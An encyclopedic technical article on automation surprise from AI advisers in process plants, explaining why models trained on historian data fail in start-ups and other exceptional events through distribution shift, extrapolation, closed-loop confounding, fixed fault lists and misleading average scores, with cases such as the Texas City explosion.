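# Automation surprise from industrial AI recommendations during exceptional events

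## Industrial AI advice and automation surprise

Automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its user did not expect, or fails to do something the user expected. The term comes from aviation research of the 1990s, but it applies equally to process plants, such as refineries, chemical works, paper mills, cement works and food factories, which turn raw materials into products by recipe. Companies have begun to equip these plants with AI models that are trained on records of past operation and advise control room operators. The advice is most likely to mislead operators in conditions that the records hardly cover, and it may do so without warning.

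### How a process plant is run

Control loops handle most of the work in a plant. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a loop as having three parts. A sensor measures a physical property such as temperature, a controller calculates a correction from the measurement and a setpoint (the target value), and an actuator, such as a valve or motor, makes the correction. Loops can be nested, so that the output of one supplies the setpoint of another. In a refinery or chemical works, a distributed control system links the local controllers under a supervisory level.

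The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant that control engineers have used as a test case since the 1990s. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) ran a version with 41 measurements, 11 valves, an agitator and nine adjustable setpoints. Its controllers recalculated their outputs every 36 seconds. Real plants can be larger, with several hundred signals.

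Operators follow all this on screens in a control room, where they can also change setpoints or take over a valve by hand. An alarm notifies them that equipment has malfunctioned or that the process has left its normal range. As *A Framework for Plant Topology Extraction Using Process Mining and Alarm Data* (2020) explains, the control system can log a message when the alarm starts, when the operator acknowledges it and when the condition returns to normal. Because the units of a plant are connected, one fault tends to spread and can set off a long run of alarms, known as an alarm flood. A database called the historian stores measurements, alarms and operator actions. The log of manual interventions is the obvious source of data for building an AI adviser, but according to *Managing the unexpected* (2025), plants rarely analyse it.

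A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and it brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. Engineers often keep it independent of the ordinary controls so that a failure there does not disable it. In the Tennessee Eastman process, interlocks halt the plant if the reactor exceeds 3,000 kilopascals or 175 °C. Alarm limits are set inside those trip limits, and the operator has to respond after the alarm and before the trip. A trip prevents the worst outcomes, but it stops production and exposes the equipment to the risks of an abrupt shutdown, and the plant then has to be restarted.

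### What the AI advises

In most industrial uses, AI advises people instead of controlling equipment directly. *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (Kotriwala, Kloepper et al., 2021), a paper on explainable AI written mainly by researchers at the automation company ABB, describes machine learning as decision support that highlights information or recommends a decision, while a person remains responsible. Some of the advice concerns the state of the plant. Fault diagnosis uses process signals, alarms and vibration data to look for the cause of an abnormality. Event prediction warns of problems such as foaming or flaring (the burning-off of gas). A soft sensor estimates a quantity that no instrument can measure directly or continuously, such as a chemical property of the product.

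Other systems advise on what to do. Setpoint optimisation looks for better targets. In *When the Plant Thinks Ahead* (November 2026), the German chemicals company Evonik lists questions facing its plants, including which temperatures are optimal, how to operate a column and how to make the best product with the least energy. An action recommender proposes a remedy once something has gone wrong. Yassaie's 2023 University of British Columbia thesis, *Data-driven fault classification and operator action recommendation in industrial control systems*, describes one with three stages. *A recommender system for human operators in industrial automation*, by Yassaie and Al-Dabbagh, tries the method on an example from power system operation.

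In the first stage, the program groups similar segments of historical data, each a sequence of time-stamped events. It measures how alike any two segments are with a variant of the Smith–Waterman algorithm, a method for finding matching stretches in protein and DNA sequences. Two episodes in which a pump trips, a low-flow alarm follows and a temperature then climbs can score as similar even if one has an extra alarm in the middle. The program then applies a form of k-medoids clustering, which picks a few real segments as representatives and assigns every other segment to the one it most resembles. It uses real segments because there is no obvious way to average event sequences, unlike temperatures.

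The next stage uses operators' ratings of actions from past episodes. Nobody has rated every action in every episode, so the table has gaps. The program fills them by collaborative filtering, which film sites use to predict how a viewer would rate a film from the ratings of similar viewers. Ordinary collaborative filtering averages the known ratings, weighted by similarity. As an invented example, suppose opening a bypass valve earned 5 points in a past episode whose similarity to the present one is 0.8, and 2 points in an episode whose similarity is 0.4. The predicted rating is then (0.8 × 5 + 0.4 × 2) / (0.8 + 0.4) = 4. Yassaie and Al-Dabbagh adapted the technique to time sequences, and their predictions use both the operators' ratings and the structural similarity of the segments. In the last stage, the program analyses the possible actions and shows the operator which to take and which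 to avoid.

With a plain weighted average, the predicted rating would still be 4 if the two similarities were 0.08 and 0.04, even though neither episode would much resemble the present one. Unless the designer adds a minimum similarity, the operator sees the same firm proposal as when the episodes are more similar.

ABB's Augmented Operator, described by Tan, Schmidt and colleagues in the company's own account, also learns from operators' past actions, extracting "blueprints" from the historian's log of valve movements, overrides and setpoint changes. The operator can then try a proposed action in a what-if model before applying it to the plant. Conventional simulators of such processes run only five to ten times faster than the process itself, so if the plant needs an hour to settle, each trial would take 6 to 12 minutes. ABB therefore trained a neural network to stand in for the simulator.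 The developers report a successful test on the Draugen oil platform off Norway, where the network had to predict, ten minutes ahead, how a change in pump speed would affect signals that can trip the system.

Tan and colleagues remark that expert operators probably know what to do in most circumstances, except perhaps in unusual and difficult ones. Yet the situations they name as suitable for blueprints are common ones, such as responding to an alarm or starting up a component. Hitachi's *Smart operation recommender system digitalizing OT knowledge to improve productivity* reports accuracy above 90 percent for predicted countermeasures on process data outside the training set. That is the company's own figure, and data outside the training set can still come from similar operating conditions, so the figure may not show how accurate the system is in unusual situations.

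### Exceptional events

An exceptional event is a plant condition that is rare or absent in a model's training data. One example is the restart of the Gulf Coast's refineries and chemical plants after Hurricane Harvey. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB, 2017) reminded companies that a start-up involves many simultaneous activities, with many automatic systems under manual control. The pandemic produced another example, when plants around the world stood idle for long periods, or ran at reduced output or with few staff. *Be Smart* (2020), guidance from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), urged companies to allow for those circumstances before restarting.

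The third example is a fault at a BP Amoco plant in Augusta, Georgia, in 2001. Mechanical trouble during an attempted start-up sent an unusually large amount of partly reacted plastic into a catch tank. The plastic foamed, spread into the pipes, hardened and blocked the vent line, and pressure built up in the tank. Three workers died when the cover blew off as they tried to open it. In its *Safety Digest* on start-ups and shutdowns, the CSB describes the plant's hazard analyses for the tank as inadequate. These cases illustrate exceptional conditions, not failures of AI advice.

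Whether an event is exceptional depends on the model's training data, so even an undramatic event can qualify. In 2008, Bayer CropScience restarted a pesticide unit in Institute, West Virginia, after a long outage in which it had upgraded the control system and replaced a pressure vessel. The vessel exploded, and two people died. But even a smooth restart would have been exceptional for a model trained on the unit's earlier years, because that data would not have included the new equipment.

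Plants spend little of their time in start-up, but a large share of their accidents happen then. The CSB repeats an estimate that process safety incidents are five times as frequent during start-up as during normal operation. That figure goes back to a 1992 review of large property losses, so it is weak evidence of the exact ratio today. The CSB also cites a 2010 study of refining, which found that half of all incidents occurred during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

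Automation gives the least help in these same periods. Kotriwala and colleagues cite an observation from *The autonomous industrial plant* (Gamer, Hoernicke and colleagues, 2020) that plants run with a high level of autonomy in stable production, but operators get very little support during transitions, start-ups, shutdowns and upsets. Gamer and colleagues graded autonomy from 0 (none) to 5 (full), on a scale modelled on the one for self-driving cars. Their observation suggests that the same plant would rank high in stable production and low during a restart.

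Vendors have since tried to close the gap. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) announced such a system for the petrochemical company Borouge International in June 2026. Two months later, Alhazmi still described most abnormal situations in continuous chemical plants as the operators' job. Operators seldom meet rare faults, as *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) points out, so they get little practice handling them. When such faults do occur, operators must act under time pressure and often during an alarm flood. The model's training data also contains few examples of these faults.

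### Automation surprise in the cockpit

Sarter, Woods and Billings described automation surprise in a 1997 handbook chapter. Woods and Sarter (1998) applied the idea to flight crews surprised by what the autoflight system did or did not do, in a report for NASA titled *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. They collected the questions pilots ask when describing such incidents, such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

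An automation surprise begins before anyone notices it. A pilot makes a wrong input, or the system changes mode by itself in response to earlier inputs and sensor readings, and the crew is then mistaken about what the automation will do. Crews generally discover this from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays, when the aircraft passes the point where it should have begun to descend or flies through its target altitude without levelling off. By then there may be too little time to recover. Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest where the automation acts without an immediate command, the users have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. They also describe an escalation principle, by which worse trouble in the underlying process requires more monitoring and communication, so the extra work of dealing with clumsy automation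 arrives when people are least able to take it on.

Automation surprises are common but mostly harmless among Dutch airline pilots. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 of them and estimated about three surprises per pilot a year. Fewer than 10 percent of the cases put the aircraft into an undesired state, and a pilot could expect a reportable occurrence only once every one to three years. Less experienced pilots had more surprises, as did those flying in more complex control modes or on duty for more than eight hours. The study did not cover industrial plants. Control rooms have different equipment and training, and the effects of a mistake may take hours to appear, so the rate of three a year cannot be applied to them.

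### Lapse or sensemaking

Researchers disagree about why automation surprises happen. *Models of Automation Surprise* (de Boer and Dekker, 2017) used the same survey to compare two accounts. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute surprise to the individual operator. When automation works well, operators come to trust it too much, pay less attention and lose track of the situation, so an operator who is surprised has failed to monitor it properly. Rankin, Woltjer and Field treat surprise as a normal part of making sense of a complex system. People interpret what they see through their current understanding until something no longer fits, then revise that understanding. Under the first account, the recommended remedy is to make users more resistant to complacency; under the second, it is practice with ambiguous and conflicting information.

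De Boer and Dekker derived different predictions from the overtrust and sensemaking accounts. If overtrust were the cause, a surprise should damage trust considerably, but 59 percent of the 180 pilots who described an event reported no change in trust and only 9 percent reported a marked fall. A complacent pilot should also need an alert or a colleague to point out the problem, but 89 percent had noticed it themselves. Pilots named a system malfunction as a cause in 63 percent of events, while they mentioned too much trust 38 times and poor situational awareness 25 times. De Boer and Dekker conclude that the sensemaking account fits better. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) presents the same contrast to system safety engineers.

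The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Pilots reported surprises they remembered, so the questionnaire could not detect lapses that nobody noticed, which are what the complacency account predicts. The comparison of causes also depends on the denominator. De Boer and Dekker give the 38 mentions of overtrust as 12 percent, which is their share of the 315 reasons given. The same 38 mentions are 21 percent of the 180 events, close to the figures for wrong manual input (24 percent) and lack of system knowledge (19 percent) if those two figures are shares of events, as the 63 percent must be.

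De Boer and Dekker take "system malfunction" to mean mostly that the pilot misunderstood a system that was working properly, because certified aircraft systems seldom fail. That may well be right for aircraft, but it would be a poor assumption for a model in a plant whose present condition lies outside the model's training data. There, the operator can understand the software and still get a wrong answer from it.

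### Surprising actions and wrong advice

Most industrial AI gives advice, unlike autoflight systems, which act directly, so the two can fail in different ways. When a controller does something unexpected, the operator has physical evidence, such as a closed valve or a falling level, though this may come late. Advice doesn't change the plant until someone accepts it. An operator may be surprised by correct advice and reject it, or may follow wrong advice that looks ordinary, which is a commission error. In the second case, the surprise comes only when the plant does not respond as expected, and by then the operator's own action is part of the problem.

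Some kinds of advice are hard to separate from automation. Once an operator accepts a recommended setpoint, the ordinary controllers work to hold the process there until the setpoint is changed. A soft sensor's estimate can appear on the screen beside real measurements and hardly look like advice. A predictor that gives no warning before an upset also fits the definition of automation surprise, since the user expected one. Operators are not well placed to catch these errors. Kotriwala and colleagues note that operators must usually respond quickly, and that their expertise often depends heavily on individual experience in the particular plant.

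There are four main remedies. Wider training adds rare conditions, such as faults and unusual start-ups, to the model's data so that fewer events are unfamiliar. With abstention, the system gives no advice when it estimates that its advice would be unreliable. Advice that operators can question includes reasons, evidence or a measure of uncertainty, which gives them a chance to find a mistake before acting on it. Some advice will still be wrong, so the fourth remedy reduces the harm it can do by combining limits on the AI with an independent fallback. Alhazmi, for example, confines the AI to bounded setpoint changes and approved procedures. The fallback can be a simpler controller, a manual procedure or a safe state, kept ready for when the AI fails.

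## Why models trained on past operation fail in exceptional events

A model fitted to plant records reproduces the relations that held when those records were made. An exceptional event can take the plant into conditions the records barely cover, or change the relations themselves. Both are forms of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

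### Distribution shift

Let x be the model's inputs at a given moment, such as temperatures, flows and valve positions. Let y be what the model has to supply, such as the quality of a product or the name of a fault. The joint probability P(x, y) describes how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs, and it has two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

P(x) describes how often the plant is in each condition, and P(y|x) describes how likely each outcome is in a given condition. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) says there is no shift when the joint probability of conditions and outcomes is the same in training and in use. In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. In semantic shift, which many authors call concept shift, P(y|x) changes and P(x) may also change.

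If a cold spell brings a plant's cooling water down to 2 °C when the lowest temperature in the records is 8 °C, P(x) changes but the physics of the heat exchangers does not. A new catalyst changes P(y|x), because the same temperature and flow now give a different yield. P(y|x) also changed for electricity forecasts during the 2020 lockdowns, when demand was different for the same hour and weather. Less dramatic events can also make a model inaccurate. According to *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026), a properly validated soft sensor can drift away from the real process after a change of feedstock, maintenance work or a switch in control policy.

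Training does not protect against either change. A fitting procedure looks for the model f with the lowest average loss on n past records,

(1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)],

where L measures the error, for example as a squared difference. What the plant needs is a low expected loss in the conditions where operators will use the model. As Tamang and colleagues explain, the training average approaches the expected loss as n grows, provided that the records are representative of those conditions. After a shift the gap can remain however large n is. Ten more years of steady production would add very little about a start-up.

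Statistical monitors can look for a change in P(x) because it shows up in the inputs. A change in P(y|x) may not show up in any input, so it can go unnoticed until the true outcomes arrive. For product quality, that can take hours or even days because plants often have to wait for a laboratory result, as *Data Quality Over Quantity*, a guide to plant data, points out (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022).

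### What the records leave out

Process historians hold enormous amounts of data, but most of it describes the same few conditions. Continuous plants are designed to run at steady state, and Siang and colleagues repeat an older description of such plants' data as "data-rich but information-poor". Rotari and Kulahci (2025), in *Correlation to causality*, found the same in their manufacturing projects. Mature industries stick to well-established operating conditions, so their data vary little. Operation and measurement also change over time, so often only a small, recent part of the data is still relevant. A plant that restarts every two years and replaced its instruments five years ago may have just two or three start-ups to build a model from.

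Data cleaning can remove records of exceptional events from the training data. Siang and colleagues advise engineers to discard points outside the normal operating range, which is sensible for a model of routine production. They also warn that a crude filter for shutdowns can delete useful data on upsets, and that the common three-sigma rule, which deletes any point more than three standard deviations from the mean, may work badly in a plant with several modes of operation. Suppose a flow averages 100 in normal production, which takes up 99 percent of the hours, and 60 during start-ups, which take up the rest, with a standard deviation of 2 in each case. The combined data have a mean of 99.6 and a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the rule deletes everything below about 86, including every hour of start-up. The operator who later uses the model cannot tell from the screen that these data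 were removed.

### Extrapolation

A model extrapolates when its inputs lie outside the conditions in its training data. Suppose that a plant's yield y depends on a setting x as follows:

y = 10x − x²

The yield rises until x = 5, where it reaches 25, and then falls. The plant has only ever run between x = 1 and x = 3, and its records cover that range evenly. The best straight line through them is

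y = 15.67 + 6(x − 2).

Substituting z = x − 2 turns the true curve into 16 + 6z − z². On this range z² averages one third, so the best line replaces −z² with −1/3. The error is never more than 0.67, and the line accounts for over 99 percent of the variation in yield. Further records from the same range would show the same close fit. At x = 8, the line predicts a yield of 51.7, but the true yield is 16.

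A setpoint optimiser using this line would always recommend the highest x within its limits, because a rising line has no peak. An operator who followed its advice and raised x from 3 to 5 would see the yield go up from 21 to 25. The model predicted 33.7, but the move would still look like a success. Raising x above 5 would lower the actual yield while the predicted yield kept rising.

This example is a pure case of covariate shift because the curve never changes. But covariate shift need not ruin a model. If the records contained no noise, an engineer who fitted a quadratic to them would recover the true curve and predict 16 at x = 8. *Interpretable neural network system identification method for two families of second-order systems* (2025) makes a similar point about models built from a list of candidate mathematical terms, which can extrapolate well if the list includes the right ones.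 The right terms can be hard to identify, though. In this example, the line and the curve differ so little between x = 1 and x = 3 that ordinary measurement noise could hide the difference.

A 2010 survey cited by Siang and colleagues found that over 90 percent of industrial soft sensors in Japan used linear methods. These methods can be a reasonable choice because many refining processes are close to linear near a given operating point, though a plant may need several linear models to cover its different states.

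Neural networks can fit curves, but they have no general advantage outside their training data. *Interpretable neural network system identification method* describes their extrapolation as generally unreliable, and not necessarily because of overfitting (fitting the noise in the training data). Training does not constrain the network's output where there are no data. A textbook treatment, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), calls failure outside the training set "almost guaranteed".

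Models do not always fail outside the range of their training data; much depends on how far outside they are used and on the process. *Neural surrogates for crystal growth dynamics with variable supersaturation* (2026) reports that one network could be used somewhat above the highest supersaturation in its training data, though its error rose sharply. Models can also fail within their training range. Another network in the study gave large errors at the low end of its range, so the researchers recommended trusting it only between 0.3 and 0.8 on their scale.

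The most favourable evidence comes from *A Simulation-Driven Digital Workflow Integrating Bayesian Optimization for Early-Stage Process Design* (2026), which compared several families of models on a simulated methyl acetate process. The more complex neural networks did better than traditional regressions, including under extrapolation, but even the best model may not be good enough to act on. The training data also came from planned simulations that covered about 52 percent of the design space, much more than a plant covers in years of running at one operating point.

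Models can also fail when familiar values occur in new combinations. Suppose an output equals 3a − b, where a is the feed rate and b the steam rate, and operators have always raised the two together so that a = b. Every record then fits the formulas a + b and 2b perfectly. If an upset raises the feed by 5 while the steam stays the same, the true output rises by 15, but the formulas predict increases of 5 and 0. The operator may have seen each reading many times before. MacGregor and Cinar, in *Monitoring, Fault Diagnosis, Fault-Tolerant Control and Optimization*, attribute this problem to routine data, in which most variables move together because a few underlying influences drive them all. They prefer latent variable models, which work with those joint movements directly. Even these models show cause and effect only for the combinations in which the plant has actually moved, and an exceptional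 event may well involve others.

### Feedback hides cause and effect

Statisticians have long distrusted "happenstance data", which come from routine operation instead of a planned experiment. Box (1996), in *Quality Quandaries*, warned that a regression on such data may predict well and still be "totally misleading" about causes. Feedback control makes this more likely, because a controller makes the inputs of a process depend on its disturbances.

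Suppose that a change in temperature T depends on a change in steam u and a disturbance d, such as warmer feed:

T = 2u + d

One extra unit of steam raises the temperature by 2 degrees. When a disturbance would raise the temperature by d degrees, the controller changes the steam by u = −0.45d units, so the temperature changes by only T = 2u + d = 0.1d degrees. For a 10-degree disturbance, the records therefore contain a 1-degree rise and a 4.5-unit cut in steam. A regression of T on u gives a slope of 0.1 / (−0.45), or about −0.22, which would imply that adding steam cools the product if the slope were interpreted as cause and effect.

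The slope describes the controller, because u always equals −4.5T in these records and −0.22 is −1/4.5. If steam had raised the temperature by 5 degrees per unit instead of 2, a controller that still set u = −4.5T would have produced the same slope. *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding* (Desai, Parimi and Singh, 2026) states the general result that least squares gives the true effect plus a bias that depends on how closely the disturbance and the input move together. In the steam example, the bias is the covariance of d and u divided by the variance of u, which is −2.22, so the estimated slope is 2 − 2.22 = −0.22.

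Process engineers have known about this for decades. Siang and colleagues retell a 1991 example from John MacGregor about a distillation column, which separates a mixture by boiling it. Returning more of the condensed vapour to the column, as reflux, makes the top product purer. Yet in the plant's data, more reflux went with lower purity, because the controller and the operators raised the reflux whenever purity fell. Closed-loop data don't always reverse the signs of a model's coefficients, although Siang and colleagues write as if they do. If someone also varied the steam in the example at random, by as much as the disturbance varies, the slope would be about 1.6, which is too low but has the right sign.

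Good control makes the problem worse because it removes most of the variation an analyst needs. In simulated control loops, *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) found correlations that did not resemble the causal links, and noted that with a strong controller the remaining error may be too small to measure. Switching the controller off may not help, because an operator who adjusts a valve in response to the temperature also provides feedback.

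Deliberate test signals help. Suppose engineers add small random changes r, unrelated to the disturbance, to the steam, so that u = −0.45d + r and T = 0.1d + 2r. Dividing the covariance of T and r by the covariance of u and r gives 2, the true effect, and Desai and colleagues prove that this works in general if the signal reaches the input. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) likewise found that some process parameters that cannot be recovered from closed-loop data become identifiable when the controller's gain is known and something excites the process. However, such tests disturb production, and Rotari and Kulahci name cost as the main deterrent to industrial experiments.

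Whether the wrong slope matters depends on how the model is used. MacGregor and Cinar distinguish passive applications, such as monitoring and soft sensors, from active ones, such as control and optimisation. Correlation is enough for passive use, but a model for active use has to represent causes correctly because someone will use it to change the process. Rotari and Kulahci illustrate the difference with a farmer who has noticed that sunny days follow evenings when the cows come home early. The farmer can use the cows to decide whether to rent a tent for a wedding, but can't get good weather by bringing them home early.

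In the same way, the formula T = −0.22u predicts the temperature perfectly as long as the controller works. Even passive use depends on that condition. In slides on latent variable models, ProSensus (2008), a company that analyses process data, required future data to have the same structure as the old. Plant start-ups often break this condition because operators then run many loops by hand. Suppose the controller is off and the temperature is 1 degree too high. An adviser built on the formula will recommend 4.5 more units of steam, which will raise the temperature by another 9 degrees. With the product now 10 degrees too hot, the adviser will recommend 45 more units. Formally, P(T|u) has changed because a person now sets u instead of the controller. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) treats it as a central problem of data-based control that engineers collect data in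 one operating environment and use them to act in another.

An operator would be unlikely to believe that steam cools the product. That error is much harder to spot in a recommendation that changes nine setpoints at once, some of which affect the product only indirectly. The first sign may be a temperature that moves the wrong way after the operator has accepted the advice, and during an upset many other things could explain that.

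### Fixed answer lists

A fault classifier matches the plant's current condition to one fault on a list. MacGregor and Cinar say such methods work on "closed sets", because engineers first list all the faults and then link patterns in the data to them. A new fault is not on the list, so a classifier that cannot reject an input will label it as one of the listed faults. Tamang and colleagues call the appearance of a new class semantic shift, and give the example of a program trained on cats and dogs that is then shown a fox.

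The answer may also come with a high percentage. Many classifiers give each fault a score and convert the scores with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. The results always add up to 100 percent. Suppose a higher score means a closer match, and a new fault produces scores of −8 for pump wear, −12 for a sticking valve and −13 for a fouled heat exchanger. None of them fits well, but softmax gives pump wear 97.6 percent. Scores of 8, 4 and 3 would give the same percentages, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The operator's screen can therefore show the same result for a fault that matches nothing on the list well as for a clear case of pump wear. The operator may send a technician to a healthy pump while the real fault continues.

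A classifier can also fail when several familiar faults occur at once. MacGregor and Cinar note that most diagnostic methods assume a single fault, and that when faults occur together, one can mask another or lead to a false diagnosis. A list of 20 faults allows 190 different pairs, and few plants will have records of more than a handful of them. This gap matters in exceptional events because a storm or a power failure can damage several pieces of equipment together.

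Some designs don't have to assign every event to a known fault. MacGregor and Cinar describe a separate statistical model for each fault, so that engineers can treat observations that match none of the models as a possible new group. In Control Engineering's *Trust and reliability are crucial for AI in industrial applications*, Nurali Virani of GE Research suggests that when a new fault occurs, a system might still rule out fault A and leave the operator to decide between B and C. That would be useful if A were impossible, but the system would need sound evidence against A in a situation it had never encountered.

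### Copied actions

An action recommender built from historian data can propose only what operators have done before, which was not necessarily the best action. Operators may have been short of time, followed a poor procedure or been lucky, and the records seldom show what would have happened if they had acted differently.

Comparing outcomes does not solve this by itself, because operators choose their actions to suit the situation. Take an invented plant with 100 mild and 100 severe upsets on record, in which operators sometimes cut the feed:

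| Upset | Recovered after cutting feed | Recovered without cutting feed |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10 of 10 (100%) | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Severe | 56 of 80 (70%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All | 66 of 90 (73%) | 89 of 110 (81%) |

Cutting the feed works better than the alternative in mild upsets and much better in severe ones, but it looks worse overall because operators mostly used it in severe upsets. A recommender that cannot distinguish mild from severe upsets would therefore advise against cutting the feed, and this advice would do the most harm in severe ones. Ratings by experienced operators, such as those Yassaie and Al-Dabbagh use, could correct some of this. But raters cannot observe how an episode would have gone if operators had acted differently, and few people may be qualified to rate rare events.

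Training data can also include bad habits as normal practice. In March 2005, an explosion during a start-up at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people after operators overfilled a distillation tower. According to the CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the liquid level had been high in most of the unit's earlier start-ups, and neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, had investigated. The refinery was not using AI advice, but a recommender trained on those start-ups would have had data in which the level was usually high and no start-up had ended in a disaster on this scale. Its advice would have looked familiar to the operators, making it harder for them to question.

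### Failing instruments

A model's data about the plant comes only from instruments, and the conditions that make an event exceptional can also make those instruments unreliable. Siang and colleagues mention pressure taps that clog in the cold and sensors calibrated for operating conditions that no longer apply. During the Texas City start-up, for example, an instrument reading was far from the true value.

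The tower was 170 feet (52 metres) tall, but its level transmitter covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. Operators had reported the transmitter as faulty, and supervisors had postponed the repair until after the start-up. For more than three hours, liquid flowed into the tower and none flowed out. These are the readings that CSB later compared with the actual level:

| Time | Level shown | Actual level |
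|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 ft (93% of scale) | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 ft (88%) | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 ft (80%) | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 ft (78%) | 158 ft |

Ten minutes after the last of these readings, liquid overflowed into the pipe at the top of the tower, and six minutes later the escaping vapour exploded. CSB concluded that the transmitter's calibration was probably wrong for the density of the liquid at operating temperature. Once liquid had covered the transmitter's whole span, a further rise could not increase the reading, but the reading still depended on the liquid's density, which was falling as the furnace heated the tower.

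A model using this transmitter would have received a level reading that was somewhat high but on the scale and slowly improving. Checking whether the reading was within its usual range would not have revealed the fault. The model's output would also have agreed with the display, and an operator could easily have taken that as confirmation, even though both figures came from the same instrument. The other safeguards did not help, because the transmitter's high-level alarm had gone off at 3:09 that morning, before the worst of the overfilling. A separate alarm switch had jammed, and the sight glass was too dirty to read.

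Old records might not have helped a model to spot the fault. The investigators found no record of work on the transmitter in the previous five years, so its readings from earlier start-ups may have been wrong too. Software could still have helped by comparing the flow into the tower with the flow out. This check relies on conservation of mass, which holds in both start-up and normal production, and it needs no examples of earlier accidents. CSB criticised the control room display for not making the imbalance between the two flows clear.

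### Average scores hide the problem

Developers usually judge a model by its average performance on test data. Suppose a model is right 99 percent of the time in normal production, which makes up 99 percent of the hours, and 40 percent of the time in the exceptional 1 percent. Its overall accuracy is

0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.984,

or 98.4 percent. If it were wrong in every exceptional hour, it would still score 98.0 percent. A rival that was right 99.5 percent of the time in normal production and always wrong in exceptional events would score 98.5 percent, so a developer who went by the average would pick the rival.

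In a plant that runs all year, the original model would be wrong for about 87 hours of normal production and 53 exceptional hours. More than a third of its errors would fall in the exceptional 1 percent of hours, when they are likely to do the most damage. CSB cites an Amoco analysis of 15 years of operations, which found that incidents were ten times as likely during start-ups as in normal operation. If the exceptional hours in the example carried ten times the normal risk, weighting each hour by its risk would lower the model's accuracy to 93.6 percent. Amoco's ratio is only a rough guide, since it covers one company's start-ups and not exceptional events in general.

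Reporting the exceptional hours separately helps, but there may be too few of them for a reliable estimate. A random test set of 1,000 hours would contain about ten. If the model got four right, the 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy would run from 12 to 74 percent. Even that range assumes the ten hours are independent, and they could all come from a single start-up. Test data from the same source as the training data can also share its biases. Kotriwala and colleagues point to models that performed well on both for this reason and then failed in deployment.

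The operator has a similar problem. Someone who has worked with the model through months of steady production has seen it give the right answer about 99 times in 100. That experience is accurate, but it is almost no guide to how the model will perform in the next start-up. Virani argues in Control Engineering that overall accuracy matters less than the expected accuracy of the current recommendation. In his example, a program for tagging maintenance records was about 80 percent accurate overall but 97 percent accurate on the cases it classed as within its competence, which were more than half of the total. If the two figures measure the same thing, accuracy on the remaining cases was at most about 63 percent.

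Developers who have a simulator can also measure how quickly a model's error grows outside the range of its training data. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks as Fast Surrogate Models for Electrochemical Flow Reactors* (2026) tests a model of such a reactor by raising one of five parameters at a time above its training range, in steps, and recording the error at each step. These results are more useful to an engineer than a single average error. But the other four parameters stay within their usual ranges, so the test doesn't cover events such as a start-up, when many conditions are unusual at once.

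## The case for training on a wider range of conditions

If a model fails during start-ups because its records hardly cover them, an obvious remedy is to add start-ups to its training. Supporters of this approach attribute failures in exceptional events to a gap in the model's training data, which engineers can fill much as they would a gap in an operator's training. In the earlier example, the plant had records only from x = 1 to x = 3, and a straight line predicted an ever-rising yield. One trial run at x = 6 would expose the error, and a curve fitted to the extended records would correct it.

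The strongest argument for this approach is that the other remedies leave the operator with less help during the event. A system that withholds advice leaves a hard problem unsolved, and a fallback may reduce production. A model trained on a wider range of conditions could give a correct recommendation when the operator most needs one. The model does not need an example of every possible event, because many different causes affect a plant through the same few mechanisms, such as a lost feed or a loss of cooling. A model that represents those mechanisms correctly might cope with a cause that was missing from its training data.

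### Simulating rare faults

Engineers can use a simulator to collect data on faults they would not repeatedly cause in a real plant, such as cutting off the feed. They write a dynamic model of the plant and its controllers and adjust it until it reproduces the records of normal operation. Then they introduce a fault, such as a sudden feed change, and let the simulated controllers respond. They repeat this with different severities, timings and production rates, and label each run with its true cause. The engineers train the diagnostic model on most of the runs, then test it on the rest and on any recorded real incidents.

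The number of possible runs grows quickly with the number of factors varied. Alhazmi varied eight factors in a stress test on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, including the type, severity and duration of the disturbance. Testing every combination of four levels per factor would take 65,536 runs. Alhazmi instead used 64 scenarios chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each factor's range into as many bands as there are runs and draws one value from each band. Simulation can also supply the combinations of faults that plant records mostly lack.

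Alhazmi trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 48 of these scenarios. It identified the right fault in 52.1 percent of tests on the other 16. The training set was small, and training on thousands of runs might give a much better result. But the test scenarios came from the same simulator and the same five families of disturbance, so faults in a real plant would probably be harder to identify.

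The wrong diagnoses did not cause any trips. When Alhazmi linked each diagnosis to a fixed response, the plant kept running in all 16 test scenarios, because one generic response, which cuts production as the reactor nears its pressure limit, worked for every type of disturbance. More specific responses depended more on a correct diagnosis. Cutting production by 25 percent at the start kept the plant running in every scenario with a lost feed, but in only 9 percent of those with a change in feed composition. An operator who mistook one disturbance for the other could therefore cause a trip.

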